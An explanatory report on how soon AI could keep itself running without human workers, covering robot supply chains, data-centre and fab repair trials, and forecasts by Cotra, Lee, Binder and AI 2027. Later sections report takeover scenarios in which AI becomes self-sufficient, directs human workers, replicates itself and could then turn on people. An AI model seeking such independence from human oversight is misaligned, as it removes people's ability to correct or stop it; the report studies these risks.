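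Humanoids would need a great many actuators. Figure says its supply chain could grow to 100,000 robots or 3 million actuators within four years, which is 30 actuators per robot. At that ratio, the 1.2 million humanoids that Bank of America forecasts for 2030 would need 36 million. Chinese factories made 635,000 industrial robots in the first seven months of 2026, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Roboty tworzą roboty*, a rate of about 1.1 million a year. If each has six joints, those robots use about 6.5 million actuators a year, less than a fifth of what the humanoids would need. The gears differ in size, and many industrial robots have fewer than six joints, but meeting the forecast would still require a very large expansion in gear making within four years.

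The strongest magnets, used in nearly all compact robot motors, contain the rare-earth metal neodymium, often with a little dysprosium or terbium so that they keep their strength when the motor gets hot. If a humanoid contains 3 kilograms of magnets, building 1.2 million a year would take 3,600 tonnes, under 2 per cent of current world output. But China makes about nine tenths of these magnets and does most of the rare-earth refining. In April 2025 it began to require export licences for several rare earths and the magnets that contain them, and Musk told investors later that month that this was affecting Optimus. Motors without rare earths are heavier for the same torque, which is a serious drawback in a robot's arm.

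The Chinese makers regard their local suppliers as a major advantage. Pang Jianxin, a vice-president of UBTECH, said that mass production is inseparable from China's supply chain, according to Antena 3's *„Roboți care construiesc roboți”*. Rzeczpospolita reports that he credits the country's large-scale production of gears, actuators and sensors with keeping costs competitive.

American companies are trying to catch up in magnets. In 2025 MP Materials, which runs a rare-earth mine in California, announced plans to raise its magnet capacity to 10,000 tonnes a year, with a new plant due to start up in 2028. That would be enough for about 3 million humanoids at 3 kilograms of magnets each, but carmakers, wind turbine makers and the US military want the same magnets.

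## Robots in data centres, power supply and chip factories

Even if robots could build more robots, AI systems would still depend on people to look after their data centres, power lines and chip factories. Software already moves computing jobs off faulty servers and adjusts the cooling, grid switches reroute power around broken lines, and overhead carriers move wafers through chip factories. The remaining work is mostly installing, connecting and repairing equipment.

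| Task | Who does it now | Already automated | Robot product or trial | Stage | Hardest step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building data centres and their power supply | Construction crews, electricians, pipefitters | Some surveying, drilling and earth-moving | Built Robotics' pile drivers, at a solar site for a Meta data centre | Commercial use outdoors | Fitting pipes and cables in a half-finished building |
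| Wiring data halls | Electricians, cable technicians | Part of the cabling, in rack factories | Microsoft's connector robots | Research | Routing flexible cables through crowded trays |
| Assembling servers | Factory workers | Placing and soldering chips on boards | Nvidia and Foxconn's robot arms; Foxconn's wheeled humanoids | Pilot | Plugging in several loose cables |
| Replacing servers and cables | Data-centre technicians | Fault detection, some rack transport | Meta's tests of Watney, Kinova and ABB robots | Supervised trials | Working among live cables without disturbing them |
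| Maintaining cooling | Mechanics, plumbers | Control of temperature and flow | Boston Dynamics' Spot, which looks for heat and leaks | Commercial use for inspection | Opening a coolant loop and sealing it again |
| Running power plants | Operators, mechanics, overhaul crews | Control of output, emergency shutdown | Crawlers and four-legged robots that inspect equipment | Commercial use for inspection | Taking apart and realigning a turbine |
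| Repairing grid lines | Line workers | Rerouting power, drone inspection | Robot arms that work on live wires | Commercial use for a few jobs, with a crew present | Reaching and repairing storm damage |
| Servicing chip-making machines | Engineers from the fab and the machine's maker | Moving wafers, monitoring machines | Lam Research's Dextro, a robot arm on a cart | In use on some etching machines | Tracing a fault without contaminating the machine |
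| Making and moving parts and materials | Miners, machinists, plant operators, drivers | Machine tools, chemical process control | Self-driving mine trucks, warehouse robots | Widespread commercial use | Repairing the machines that do the work |

Robots have got furthest with inspection, because a machine that only looks at equipment is unlikely to break it. Jacobs, in *Data centers are turning to $200,000 robot dogs to guard the facilities*, reports that Novva, a data-centre company in Utah, uses several Boston Dynamics Spot robot dogs with thermal cameras to find overheating power units. A Spot costs $175,000 to $300,000, and Boston Dynamics says most customers recover that within 18 months. To do so, the robot would have to save $117,000 to $200,000 a year, roughly the $150,000 that a human guard costs. When a Spot finds an overheating unit, it alerts a technician, who has to do the repair.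 Google's AI system for controlling data-centre cooling, which cut cooling energy by up to 40 per cent in a 2016 test, also can't do physical repairs such as replacing a pump, although it can change the pump's speed.

### Replacing a failed server

Nvidia's GB300 NVL72 is a liquid-cooled rack that links 72 GPUs in 18 trays. If a GPU fails, restarting its tray or sliding it out and back in sometimes clears the fault. If not, a technician checks the indicator lights to confirm the tray, disconnects it and pulls it out. In some racks the coolant couplings disconnect automatically as the tray slides out, and in others the technician releases the hoses by hand. A tray can weigh around 30 kilograms, about as much as Atlas can carry for sustained work.

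The quickest repair is often to fit a spare tray and send the faulty one to a workshop to have its board replaced. The technician has to insert the spare straight, because its rear connectors meet the rack's out of sight and a bent pin can disable the whole rack. They then plug every cable back into its original port, check for leaks and run a test.

Robots can plug in cables under controlled conditions. In *Industrial Dexterity Benchmark* (2026), an arm with a camera and a force sensor on its wrist inserts six connectors into a test board. Software fits a three-dimensional model of the connector to the camera image to work out where the arm should grip. The arm then uses the camera to line up the connector's clip with its latch, and the force sensor to detect whether the connector has gone in. If it hasn't, the arm moves the connector in a small spiral until it finds the socket. The method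 assumes that each connector already hangs within 5 centimetres of its socket, with the cable within 45 degrees of vertical. In a working rack, the robot would first have to find the right cable among dozens of others and free it.

When robots repair servers, mistakes cost much more than slowness. If an hour on one GPU sells for $3, a failed tray with four GPUs loses $12 of revenue an hour. A technician paid $50 an hour who fixes it in half an hour costs $25. A robot that takes two and a half hours saves that $25 but loses another $24 of revenue, so it roughly breaks even. If the robot damages the rack and takes all 72 GPUs offline for three days, the owner loses about $15,600, more than the wages saved on 600 repairs. Robots make more sense where technicians are scarce, since a tray that waits a day for repair loses $288.

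### Trials at Meta and Microsoft

Meta's work on repair robots is the most advanced that is publicly known. TechRepublic's *Meta Tests Robot Technicians* (2026) summarises a WIRED investigation, based on interviews with current and former employees, that is the source of much of this information. A pair of two-armed Watney robots has been doing cabling work at Meta's site in Altoona, Iowa, since June 2025. They are slower than technicians and work under supervision. Meta is also testing a Kinova arm that switches servers off and on again, and ABB machines that reseat components at its Prometheus data centre in Ohio. TechRadar's *Meta is testing robot arms inside data centers* describes the Ohio machine as an arm on something like a scissor lift.

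One worker told WIRED that a successful cable-swapping robot could eliminate up to 80 per cent of the work in some roles, which TechRadar's headline turned into up to 80 per cent of human workload. Meta has acknowledged internally that robots aren't equipped for the intensive cabling of GB300 systems, TechRepublic reports. Meta's simpler inventory robot also inspects faults, but its camera sees only in greyscale, so it can't tell a green light from a red one, according to Assodigitale's *Meta testa robot per automatizzare le attività nei suoi data center* (2026). Helen Oleynikova, who runs the start-up Exclaim Robotics, told WIRED that there had been "a lot of pilots and demos, but no provable working solution".

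Microsoft's work is still research. *CRAFT*, a page about one of its robotics teams, describes robots that replace optical transceivers, the small plug-in modules that connect a switch to fibre cables. To reach a port behind other cables, one arm slides a tool shaped like a pair of chopsticks between them to open a gap, and a second arm inserts the transceiver, so the robot doesn't have to pick up cables one at a time. The team also had a robot remove and replace every connector on a switch for Nvidia's GB200, the predecessor of the GB300. The team reports a "high success rate" for insertions but gives no number, and it doesn't mention any use in a working data centre.

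OpenAI has said only that it is working on humanoids and machines for data centres, and its job listings mention robots to support skilled workers. Google and Amazon have published much less about repair robots for their own data centres, although both have the technology to try them.

Few people work in a finished data centre. The Information Age article *Meta’s robots threaten data centre jobs* reports that Meta's Hyperion data centre in Louisiana should create 7,500 jobs during construction and 1,000 permanent ones. It also cites an estimate that AI data centres typically employ 15 to 300 people. If robots did 80 per cent of the work at Hyperion, about 200 permanent jobs would remain. Cotra guesses that tens of millions of people sustain today's AI. Nearly all of them work outside finished data centres.

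### Robots on the server assembly line

Foxconn, the Taiwanese manufacturer best known for assembling iPhones, says it builds about 40 per cent of the world's AI servers. *Foxconn Chairman Young Liu Wants to Build Half the World's A.I. Servers* (Observer, 2026) reports that Liu is aiming for 45 per cent as early as 2027. The company therefore has more to gain than almost any other from robots that can assemble servers.

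In October 2026 Nvidia published results from robot arms it developed with Foxconn to help assemble GB300 trays. The arms' jobs included fitting the busbar, a metal bar that distributes power inside the tray, and plugging in sets of four connectors. World Journal's *Nvidia攜鴻海攻AI 機器人幫大忙 伺服器產線自動化首曝光* says that the engineers used 3D-printed fingers that adapt to the part, precise force sensors, and software trained to find tiny connectors among shiny surfaces. The arms fitted the busbar correctly in more than 95 per cent of attempts and the connectors in about 90 to 95 per cent, taking at most twice as long as a skilled worker.

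ServerNews' *«Машины, которые делают машины»* (2026) compares these figures, which World Journal presents as a triumph, with Nvidia's targets. Fitting the busbar took 160 seconds against a target of 124, and the target success rate was 99.5 per cent. If each of a rack's 18 trays has one busbar, about 40 per cent of racks would get through without a mistake at a 95 per cent success rate, compared with 91 per cent at the target rate. ServerNews concludes that the system is not ready for mass use.

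Robots do better with connectors when the setting varies less. *MCFR* (Shen, Wang and Wu, 2026) reports an average success rate of 99.25 per cent in real insertions of the small connectors that join circuit boards, including on a phone assembly task. The cameras viewed the parts from a fixed position, and the software masked out the background. *Automated Terminal-to-Housing Assembly System for Flat Ribbon Cable Harness* (Choi, Seo and colleagues, 2026) describes a machine that inserts all the metal ends of a ribbon cable without cameras, using only mechanical movements. A robot can't insert the ends one by one, because the ribbon ties them together. The machine has worked only in the laboratory.

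Foxconn is also trying humanoids, on a very small scale. In October 2025 it announced that it would use them at its Houston plant, which makes Nvidia's AI servers. The Star's *Foxconn to deploy humanoid robots at Houston AI server plant* (2025) gave the target as the first quarter of 2026. By the spring the plan was for "fewer than 10" in mid-April, according to a Foxconn engineer interviewed in *Foxconn's Humanoid Push Will Start Small in Houston, Engineer Says* (Tuddenham and Sahota, 2026). The robots have wheels and fixed grippers, and at a trade fair they moved parts and fastened screws. The engineer had no timeline for harder tasks. In late October an executive said that more than ten were at work in Texas (Business Standard, *Foxconn working on new tie-up with OpenAI, says no AI bubble*, 2026). Foxconn has six factory buildings in Houston, so ten robots can hardly affect how many people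 it needs there.

Foxconn gave robots less prominence at its annual technology show in 2026 than in 2025, and emphasised industrial and medical machines over two-legged ones (Liao, 2026, *Foxconn charts its own path beyond humanoid robot hype*). Foxconn also has a joint venture with Intrinsic, an Alphabet company that makes software for industrial robots. In its report on the venture, Fortune (2025) noted that human labour is often still the better option for manufacturers that need flexibility.

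The simplest way to automate cabling may be to remove the cables. Foxconn (2026) showed a server tray without internal cables, hoses or fans as part of its work on Nvidia's next platform, Vera Rubin. Nvidia claims that its cable-free trays are up to 18 times as fast to assemble and service as the previous generation. World Journal reports that a Foxconn subsidiary built Vera Rubin racks on a "100 per cent automated" line, but doesn't say which steps that covers.

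OpenAI may have some influence over such designs. In November 2025 it agreed to develop server hardware with Foxconn, including cabling and cooling parts, without committing to buy anything. Joseph Wolff, who runs the server maker eRacks Systems, told Observer that if the two companies settle on a design, the rest of the industry tends to follow. A rack that robots could service easily might therefore spread quickly, but neither company has announced one.

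### Wiring a new data hall

Before any server arrives, electricians install the heavy copper conductors that carry power across the hall, and other crews hang metal trays from the ceiling to hold the data cables. Each tray needs anchor holes in the concrete, and the toolmaker Hilti sells a robot that drills them from a digital plan. Once the racks are in place, technicians lay fibre cables along the trays, label both ends, plug them in and test every link.

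A cluster of 10,000 GPUs with two layers of switches needs about two cables per GPU, or 20,000 cables with 40,000 plugs. If each plug takes five minutes, including cleaning and labelling, connecting them all takes about 3,300 hours, or two months for ten people. A robot with the 99.25 per cent success rate reported by Shen and colleagues would leave 300 bad connections, which someone would then have to find.

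Besides plugging in a cable, a technician has to thread its long, flexible length past hundreds of others without bending it too sharply. The glass core of the fibre often used for longer links is about 9 thousandths of a millimetre wide, so a speck of dust on the end can block the light. Technicians check the ends with a microscope and wipe them before connecting the cable. Machines can do this on a bench, but a robot in a data hall would have to do it high up, where technicians need a ladder.

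Companies are avoiding much of this work by moving it to factories. Each of Nvidia's NVL72 racks contains more than 5,000 copper cables, which the manufacturer installs in advance. Foxconn's October exhibits went further, with complete Vera Rubin racks inside modular containers. Its partners would assemble and check the equipment before shipping it, then connect each container to power, cooling and networks at the site. Workers would still make these final connections, but there would be far fewer to make, and factory robots could do more of the other work because the parts would always be in the same place.

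### Construction robots and power supply

The best-known attempt to automate data-centre construction comes from SoftBank, the Japanese technology investor. In April 2026 it was reported to be setting up a company called Roze to build data centres with the help of robots. Capacity (2026) reported a target valuation of $100 billion, although Roze had not shipped a product or published any revenue, and SoftBank declined to comment. SoftBank agreed in 2025 to buy ABB's robotics business for $5.4 billion, and SiliconANGLE (2026) suggested that Roze might use ABB's arms for welding. SiliconANGLE also noted that SoftBank had earlier announced plans for robots that install servers, inspect them for faults and replace them.

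Construction robots already do useful work where a job is large and repetitive. At a solar site that will help power Meta's Hyperion data centre, ten 72-ton machines together drive nearly 1,000 steel piles a day, according to eWeek's *Meta's Largest Data Center Project Is Bringing in 72-Ton Robots*. Built Robotics makes them by adding sensors, cameras and software to ordinary construction machines, and they work inside marked-off areas. The job suits robots because the piles are alike, the ground is open and no one has to stand nearby.

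Hyperion will also draw on new gas-fired power plants, which need much more upkeep than solar panels. Every few years, a specialist crew lifts the casing off a gas turbine, replaces worn blades and reassembles it with very small clearances. Small robots can crawl inside a generator to inspect it, and software runs the plant from day to day, but no robot on sale can do the overhaul.

State Grid, China's largest grid company, uses robots on power lines to connect live wires from a raised platform while a crew supervises from the ground. This keeps people away from high voltage on routine jobs. After a storm, however, the crew may have to clear a fallen tree, replace a pole and splice a broken wire in the mud, and the damage differs from site to site.

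### Servicing a lithography machine

ASML's most advanced machines print circuits with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. To make the light, a laser hits tiny droplets of molten tin about 50,000 times a second. A mirror called the collector, about 65 centimetres across, gathers the light, and more mirrors direct it through a patterned mask and onto the wafer. This happens in a vacuum because air absorbs EUV light. The stage that holds the wafer must keep its position to within about a nanometre, a millionth of a millimetre.

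Tin gradually builds up on the collector mirror and dims the light, so engineers have to replace the mirror from time to time. They stop the machine, let air into the source chamber, open it without bringing in dust, lift the mirror out with special equipment and fit a clean one. Then they align it, pump the air out again, recalibrate the machine and print test wafers. Unplanned faults can be much harder to fix than this planned job. If successive layers of a chip stop lining up, the cause could be heat, vibration, the wafer stage, a mirror or an earlier step on another machine, and much of the skill is in deciding which parts to leave in place.

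Delays in repairing an EUV machine are extremely expensive. Suppose a machine makes 200 exposures an hour, each wafer needs 20 of them, and a finished wafer sells for $20,000. If that machine limits the fab's output, an idle hour costs $200,000 in lost sales, and an idle day costs nearly $5 million. Wages are trivial by comparison, so a fab would buy a service robot for faster repairs or fewer mistakes. It would also be very reluctant to let a robot practise on the machine. The world has only a few hundred EUV machines, far too few to produce thousands of demonstrations of each kind of repair.

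Robots have begun to help maintain simpler chip-making equipment. In December 2024 the American company Lam Research introduced Dextro, a robotic arm for servicing its etching machines. A technician wheels the arm up to the machine and guides it as it installs parts, tightens bolts to an exact torque or cleans deposits from the chamber. Lam says that Dextro places some parts more than twice as accurately as people do. Etching suits robots better because a fab has many similar machines that need the same cleaning repeatedly.

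Engineers at Fermilab, an American particle physics laboratory, used a robot arm to help assemble a string of superconducting cavities, the metal chambers that accelerate particles in a beam. The work has to stay extremely clean because dust inside a cavity can ruin its performance, and people are a major source of dust. The team completed the string in October 2025 after three years of developing the system, according to *First Cobotic-Assisted String Assembly of PIP-II SSR2 Cavities at Fermilab* (2026), and people still did some steps by hand. At that rate, partly automating the assembly of a lithography machine, which involves hundreds of different jobs, could take decades. The Fermilab team expects its system to adapt to other precise work, so later jobs should go faster.

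An engineer's knowledge may be easier to replace than their manual work. When the pandemic stopped travel in 2020, ASML's specialists used augmented-reality headsets to guide customers' staff through repairs remotely. An AI system with access to the manuals, sensor readings and repair records might one day do part of the specialist's job. That would reduce the dependence on rare expertise, which Lee considered the real bottleneck, but customers would still need a trained person beside the machine.

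### Tesla's chip, battery and energy plants

Tesla is trying to own more links in this chain than any other humanoid maker. The summary of its third-quarter results, quoted by ETV Bharat, lists lithium refining and production of cathodes (a battery electrode) in Texas, battery cells in Nevada, and a new Texas factory for Megapacks, its container-sized grid batteries. It also mentions its humanoid robot, Optimus, and a chip factory under construction in Austin. Tesla markets the Megapack to data centres because it smooths out sudden changes in their power demand and helps new ones connect to the grid.

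Tesla installed 13.7 gigawatt-hours of storage in the quarter and has sold nearly all the Megapacks it can deliver in 2027, according to Eastmoney's *特斯拉财报会* (2026), a Chinese translation of the earnings call. Fully charged, the storage installed that quarter could run a one-gigawatt data centre for less than 14 hours, about the length of a winter night. Batteries charged by solar panels could form a power supply with few moving parts and no fuel deliveries, which would need fewer people to maintain it than a gas plant does.

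The chip factory, which Musk calls Terafab, is the most ambitious part. Tesla plans to start testing its equipment in the first half of 2027, hopes for a first test chip around May or June, and aims to make a useful chip in volume by the third quarter of 2028. Eastmoney reports that the total cost could exceed $100 billion, which is five years of Tesla's capital spending at the 2026 rate. TSMC, with decades of experience, took more than three years from the start of construction to volume production at its first Arizona fab. Tesla has never run a chip factory, so its 2028 target looks optimistic.

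Owning the plants doesn't remove the need for outside suppliers or maintenance staff. Terafab would need lithography machines, and ASML is the only company that makes the EUV ones. The refinery needs ore from mines. On the call, Musk described Terafab as essential for expanding Optimus because it would supply the robots' chips. He didn't present it as a place for them to work, and Tesla hasn't reported using Optimus to maintain equipment at its plants.

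Common ownership gives Tesla an advantage over a start-up. If Optimus becomes good enough to carry battery parts or inspect a pump, Tesla can try it at its own sites without persuading a customer, and can change the plant to suit the robot. Musk's talk of vertical integration still warrants caution, because Optimus has no finished hand.

### How far commercial robot skills carry over

Most robots sold to factories and warehouses carry things, and they should transfer well to data centres, which have smooth floors, wide aisles and racks in known positions. A machine that moves carts in an Amazon warehouse would do much the same job in a data centre. Meta already uses self-driving rack movers at several of its sites. Carrying spare parts to technicians would be a natural next step, though it would save them only the walking.

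Skill at sorting parts carries over less well. A robot that can pick the right bracket out of a box could probably pick the right cable from a shelf, since both tasks depend on recognising an object and finding a grip. Installing a server tray is harder. A bracket sits loosely in its tray, and a worker can move it if it is slightly out of place, but a server tray has to line up with connectors that the robot's camera can't see, and pushing too hard can break them. Experience with loading sheet metal at BMW, where the tolerance was five millimetres, would help very little with installing server trays.

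Housework is closer to repair work than either of these, because homes are cluttered and change from day to day. Cables sag and tangle much as laundry does, and a robot that learns to reach behind a sofa without knocking over a lamp is practising a skill that technicians use all the time. If household robots sell in large numbers, their makers could collect far more experience with soft objects than any data-centre operator could. However, the owner of a $3 million rack will probably be less tolerant of a bent connector than a family is of a broken dish.

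Repair also differs from all three in the condition of the objects. Factory robots mostly handle new parts of a known shape, whereas a technician has to deal with corroded bolts, stripped screws, brittle plastic clips and cables plugged into the wrong port. A training set of successful insertions contains few examples of these problems.

Redesigning the equipment can remove some of these difficulties, as Nvidia's cable-free trays do. How soon that helps depends on how often owners replace their equipment. A data centre replaces its servers every five to seven years, so it could switch within that time to trays that robots can handle. Utilities expect a transmission line to last fifty years or more, so for decades any robot that repairs the grid will have to work on equipment designed for people.

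## When would AI stop needing human workers?

Cotra's and Lee's median forecasts for self-sufficient AI are at least 40 years apart. Cotra wrote in January 2026 that it might arrive within five years. Lee put the chance of it arriving within 20 years at less than 10 per cent, and of it never arriving at 10 to 20 per cent. They disagree about robots, but "doing without human workers" can also mean three different things, which could happen years apart.

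| Threshold | What it requires | What could delay it |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Robots can do every task that chips, power and repairs need, at some cost | Hands, touch, unusual faults |
| Survival | Enough robots are in place to run a minimal set of power plants, factories and data centres | Robot production, installation |
| Growth | Robots make more robots, chips and power plants without human labour | Mines, machine tools, time to build factories |

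Cotra's definition uses the growth threshold, because it requires an AI population that can copy itself indefinitely. To maintain its current size, an AI population would only need to meet the survival threshold.

In a later essay in Planned Obsolescence, Cotra called the point at which machines can first produce any output in an industry without people "adequacy". Farming is far from adequacy, since tractors and combine harvesters would stand idle if every farmer stopped work. She pointed out that AI could reach adequacy in AI research without anyone noticing, because nobody would hand the work over to systems that could barely do it. The same probably applies to a power plant or a chip factory, where the only full test is to run it without workers. Outsiders might therefore not learn that AI had passed the survival threshold until some time afterwards.

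### Why capable robots would come before enough robots

One slow and expensive robot is enough to show that AI can do a physical task. The robot arms that Robocurve used to stand bottles upright would count as evidence for that task, although the AI processing cost thousands of dollars for work a human does in an hour. For AI to survive without human workers, factories must make millions of robots, and somebody must install them.

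*How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a report for Epoch AI, examines what would happen if robots suddenly became able to do most manual work. Building a new factory takes at least six to nine months in China and two years or more in most Western countries, though an American car plant can be converted in six to ten months. Gearboxes are the scarcest part. If all the planetary gearboxes now made went into humanoids, they would supply only about 500,000 robots a year, about 30 times the number made in 2025.

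Denain and Rivière think that if demand jumped at the end of 2027, the world could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoid robots a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million. They assume that money isn't a constraint and that ordinary engineers and managers run the expansion. They also leave out any help from the robots themselves, so the forecast is probably too low for a world with very capable AI.

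How soon there would be enough robots also depends on how many workers they have to replace and how much work each robot does. The next table assumes robot output in the middle of the plausible range, rising smoothly from 200,000 to 7.5 million a year over three years and then staying there. It also assumes that each robot lasts four years and that all of them work on keeping AI running. In the middle row, each robot does the equivalent of 2,400 hours of human work a year, as in the earlier cost example, or about as much as 1.2 full-time workers.

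| Work done by each robot | To replace 1 million workers | To replace 10 million | To replace 30 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 workers (human speed, nearly round the clock) | Under 1 year | 2.3 years | 3.2 years |
| 1.2 workers | 1.5 years | 3.3 years | 5.7 years |
| Half a worker | 2.1 years | 4.9 years | Never |

The last entry is "never" because the job would take 60 million robots, and the fleet can't exceed 30 million, which is the production rate multiplied by a robot's lifetime. Making robots last longer would raise that limit as much as a proportional increase in production. The times would be shorter if many of the workers were engineers or planners, whom software could replace without robots, and longer if most robots went to warehouses and homes.

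### The case for a short interval

The fastest detailed timetable is in *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025. In it, AI is far more intelligent than any human by mid-2028. The United States and China set up special economic zones with few regulations, where AI plans the economy and most new factories are used to build more factories. By the end of 2028, the zones make a million robots a month. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* gives 2030, about two years after the zones start, as the earliest date at which the AI could survive without people and so turn on them.

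This is possible partly because the AI uses human workers before good robots are available. Displaced workers come to the zones for very high pay, and the AI tells them what to do through smartphones and augmented-reality glasses, down to "every detail of factory construction". *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of the research group Forethought, describes a similar sequence, in which AI directs human workers before robots replace them.

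According to the notes to AI 2027, the scenario also relies on converting existing factories about five times as fast as carmakers did in the Second World War. Denain and Rivière report that the United States took four years to build a synthetic-rubber industry from almost nothing during that war. At five times the speed, that would take less than ten months. Building a million humanoids a month would also require about 24 times the current output of planetary gearboxes. Denain and Rivière consider a 10- to 30-fold increase plausible by the end of 2030 after a jump in demand, but in AI 2027 the increase happens within about a year. The date would change considerably if AI could not speed up industry this much, or if robots needed fewer gears.

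The notes estimate that the robot economy would double in about a year, or faster while it could still buy from the human economy. They cite, as one reason, Tesla's Shanghai factory, which makes about 1.5 million tonnes of cars a year and probably weighs well under a million tonnes itself. This is weak evidence, because the factory doesn't make more factories, and the steel mills, machine-tool makers and mines in its supply chain also have to double.

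Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, dealt with that problem in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026) by using US government tables that record what every industry buys from every other. Binder covered 402 industries and calculated how fast output could grow if robots and computers did all the work and the economy reinvested everything it made. For example, if $100 of factories, machines and robots makes $80 of new ones in a year while $10 wears out, the stock grows by 70 per cent and doubles in about 16 months. Today's economy can't grow this way because there would be no workers for the extra factories.

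Binder's answer was a doubling about once a year with the production methods of 2017. The more technical *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 1* (Binder, 2026) tested this result in several ways:

- If robots and computing cost ten times as much as he expected, the economy would still double in just over two years, with factories running at their present hours.
- Lower-grade ores would slow growth only slightly, because mining is a small part of the economy.
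- Oil would run short, and an economy that switched to solar power or nuclear plants would double in closer to two years than one.
- If people consumed half the output, doubling would take about 20 months.

Those figures describe an economy that already consists mostly of robots and heavy industry, and getting there would take longer. In Binder's model, total output takes several years to double. Electricity generation doubles in about four years, then doubles again in two more. Robot production rises from almost nothing to tens of millions within a few years. Trammell and Korinek, two economists who reviewed theories of growth under advanced AI, also concluded that fully automating production would raise growth dramatically, even without automating research.

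Binder's argument depends most on the claim that an AI able to do every remote job could also operate a robot. He argues that remote jobs such as animation and mechanical engineering already require spatial reasoning and real-time control. He also thinks hardware is good enough, since amputees farm and weld with a hook made of two rigid fingers. The comparison is helpful, but a person wearing a hook can feel the pull of its cable and has an arm and body that heal. In simulation, the language models that Artificial Analysis tested could direct a humanoid but could barely load a dishwasher. These failures don't refute Binder, who says current systems are not close to doing all remote work, but they are a reason to treat his claim as unproven.

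A robot's price matters less than one might expect. Binder calculates that a $30,000 robot replacing a $30-an-hour worker around the clock would pay for itself in six weeks. The $100,000 robot in the earlier example, working at half speed, would take just over two years. Companies would still buy it, though they would be slower to build a new factory to make its gears.

### The case for a long interval

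Lee expects it to take 10 to 20 years to get from the first robot with all the physical abilities of a person to 100 million or a billion reliable ones. He bases this on how slowly other robots have spread. Six years before the debate, he went to George Mason University to see Starship's wheeled lunch-delivery robots. They worked well, and he thought they would soon be everywhere. The company has grown a lot since, but they still aren't, and Lee suspects that repairs, human helpers and thin profits have held them back. Similarly, Waymo's self-driving software handled about 99 per cent of cases a decade ago, and nobody could predict how long the rest would take.

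Those examples may overstate the delay. Delivering lunch earns little, but a robot that could do most manual work would be worth a great deal, so investors would accept more trouble to get it. Lee also said that a rapid rise in the number of humanoids, even mediocre ones, would suggest he was wrong. Cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could do most jobs if people redesigned machines to have bigger knobs.

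Reliability is a stronger argument, and a robot fleet needs a minimum level of it to sustain itself as well as to make a profit. If a robot takes 1,000 hours of work to make, as in the earlier example, it has to do 1,000 hours of human work before it wears out just to replace itself, which takes five months at 2,400 hours a year. A robot that lasted three months would take more work to replace than it had done, however good its software. One that lasted four years would do 9,600 hours, so replacing it would use only about a tenth of its work. Existing humanoids may already last long enough in easy jobs, but a hand that wears out after a month of tightening screws would add a lot to the work needed to maintain the robot.

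Rare tasks affect the three thresholds differently. Binder argues that if people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it ran out of workers, because everybody freed from the other 19 could do the remaining one. A 20-fold increase is a little over four doublings, so at one doubling a year developers would have more than four years to automate the last task. This is a good reason to think rare tasks would not prevent fast growth, provided the freed workers can learn the task and live near it. However, an economy that needs humans for one essential task in 20 would still stop without them.

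How soon an AI would stop running without human workers depends on which tasks its robots can't do. A storm-damaged power line might need repair within days, while a gas turbine needs an overhaul every few years. An AI whose robots could do only the urgent jobs might keep running long enough to learn the others. At Lee's 95 to 99 per cent automation, AI would still depend heavily on human workers if the remaining jobs were urgent, but much less if they came up once in five years.

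Cotra gave two answers to Lee's point that much of the skill in chipmaking isn't written down. First, companies would train AI on that skill because replacing scarce experts is profitable. Second, more intelligent systems would be better at working things out from textbooks and by trial and error. The first answer works only for jobs that come up often enough to provide training data. The second requires time as well as intelligence. If existing GPUs last five to seven years and a chip spends two or three months in a fab, an AI that had lost its human experts would have time for roughly 20 to 40 consecutive full production runs. It could test many single steps in parallel and more quickly, so this might be enough, especially if people had left the machines working. Lee's guess of decades was for the rest of humanity, which would learn more slowly than many cooperating copies of a very capable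 AI.

Cotra also considers a route that avoids robots. A superintelligent AI might direct laboratory research to create tiny, partly biological machines that could copy themselves and then build what it needed. Lee suspects that would take decades of new science. If Cotra is right, trends in humanoid production would give little warning.

| Source | Starting point | End point | Time between them | Main assumption |
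|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI 2027 | Special economic zones in 2028 | AI could survive without people | About 2 years | Superintelligent AI runs industry |
| Cotra | AI and robots able to do all the work | Wide use throughout the AI supply chain | Up to a couple of years | Chip and AI companies already use a lot of automation |
| Denain and Rivière | Sudden demand for capable robots | 5 to 10 million humanoids a year | About 3 years | Ordinary managers, unlimited money |
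| Binder | AI able to do all human cognitive work | Total output doubles | Several years | Such AI can also operate robots |
| Lee | One robot with a person's physical abilities | 100 million to a billion robots | 10 to 20 years | Robots spread about as slowly as before |

Part of the difference is that Lee's endpoint is much more demanding than the others. If Cotra's guess about the workforce is right, ten million robots might be enough for AI to survive, and the world could have that many well before it had 100 million.

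### How few people and plants could keep AI running?

Cotra imagined millions of robots doing nearly all the work, with only thousands of people doing the rest, wearing cameras and earpieces and following an AI's instructions. Lee agreed that AI could run a society this way a decade or more before robots could do everything cheaply, if people put up with it. But he thought it would take tens of millions of people, because the jobs are scattered around the world.

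When AI could stop needing human workers depends mostly on how much of its supply chain is counted. The Hyperion data centre should have about 1,000 permanent staff. A one-gigawatt nuclear plant typically employs 500 to 800 people, and TSMC expects its first three chip factories in Arizona to employ about 6,000. Together, these sites would employ fewer than 10,000 people. However, ASML has more than 40,000 employees and TSMC more than 80,000, and each buys from thousands of suppliers.

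Robot factories show the same pattern. Denain and Rivière estimate that making 10 million humanoids a year would take about 20 plants the size of Tesla's in Texas and 40,000 to 120,000 people to run them. That is 8 to 24 hours of work per robot, well below the roughly 100 hours implied by Agility's staffing plan. If the parts for each robot took another 900 hours, as in the earlier example, suppliers would need 4.5 million workers, about 40 to 110 times as many as the robot plants.

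An AI that only had to survive would need much less industry. Cotra notes that AI systems might at first increase their numbers by compressing themselves into smaller models, which would need no new chips. If an AI population shrank to 100,000 GPUs that each lasted six years, it would have to replace about 17,000 a year. That would take roughly 1,000 wafers, less than a day's output at one of TSMC's largest fabs.

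To make even one wafer, a fab needs nearly all of its different machines and the specialists or robots to maintain them. The minimum therefore depends less on how many chips the AI needs than on how many different skills it takes to make one. Older types of chip don't need EUV machines, so making them would take fewer skills, but they would use more electricity for the same computing. One reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 1* suggested that chipmakers might struggle to expand EUV production quickly but could easily make more chips of older designs.

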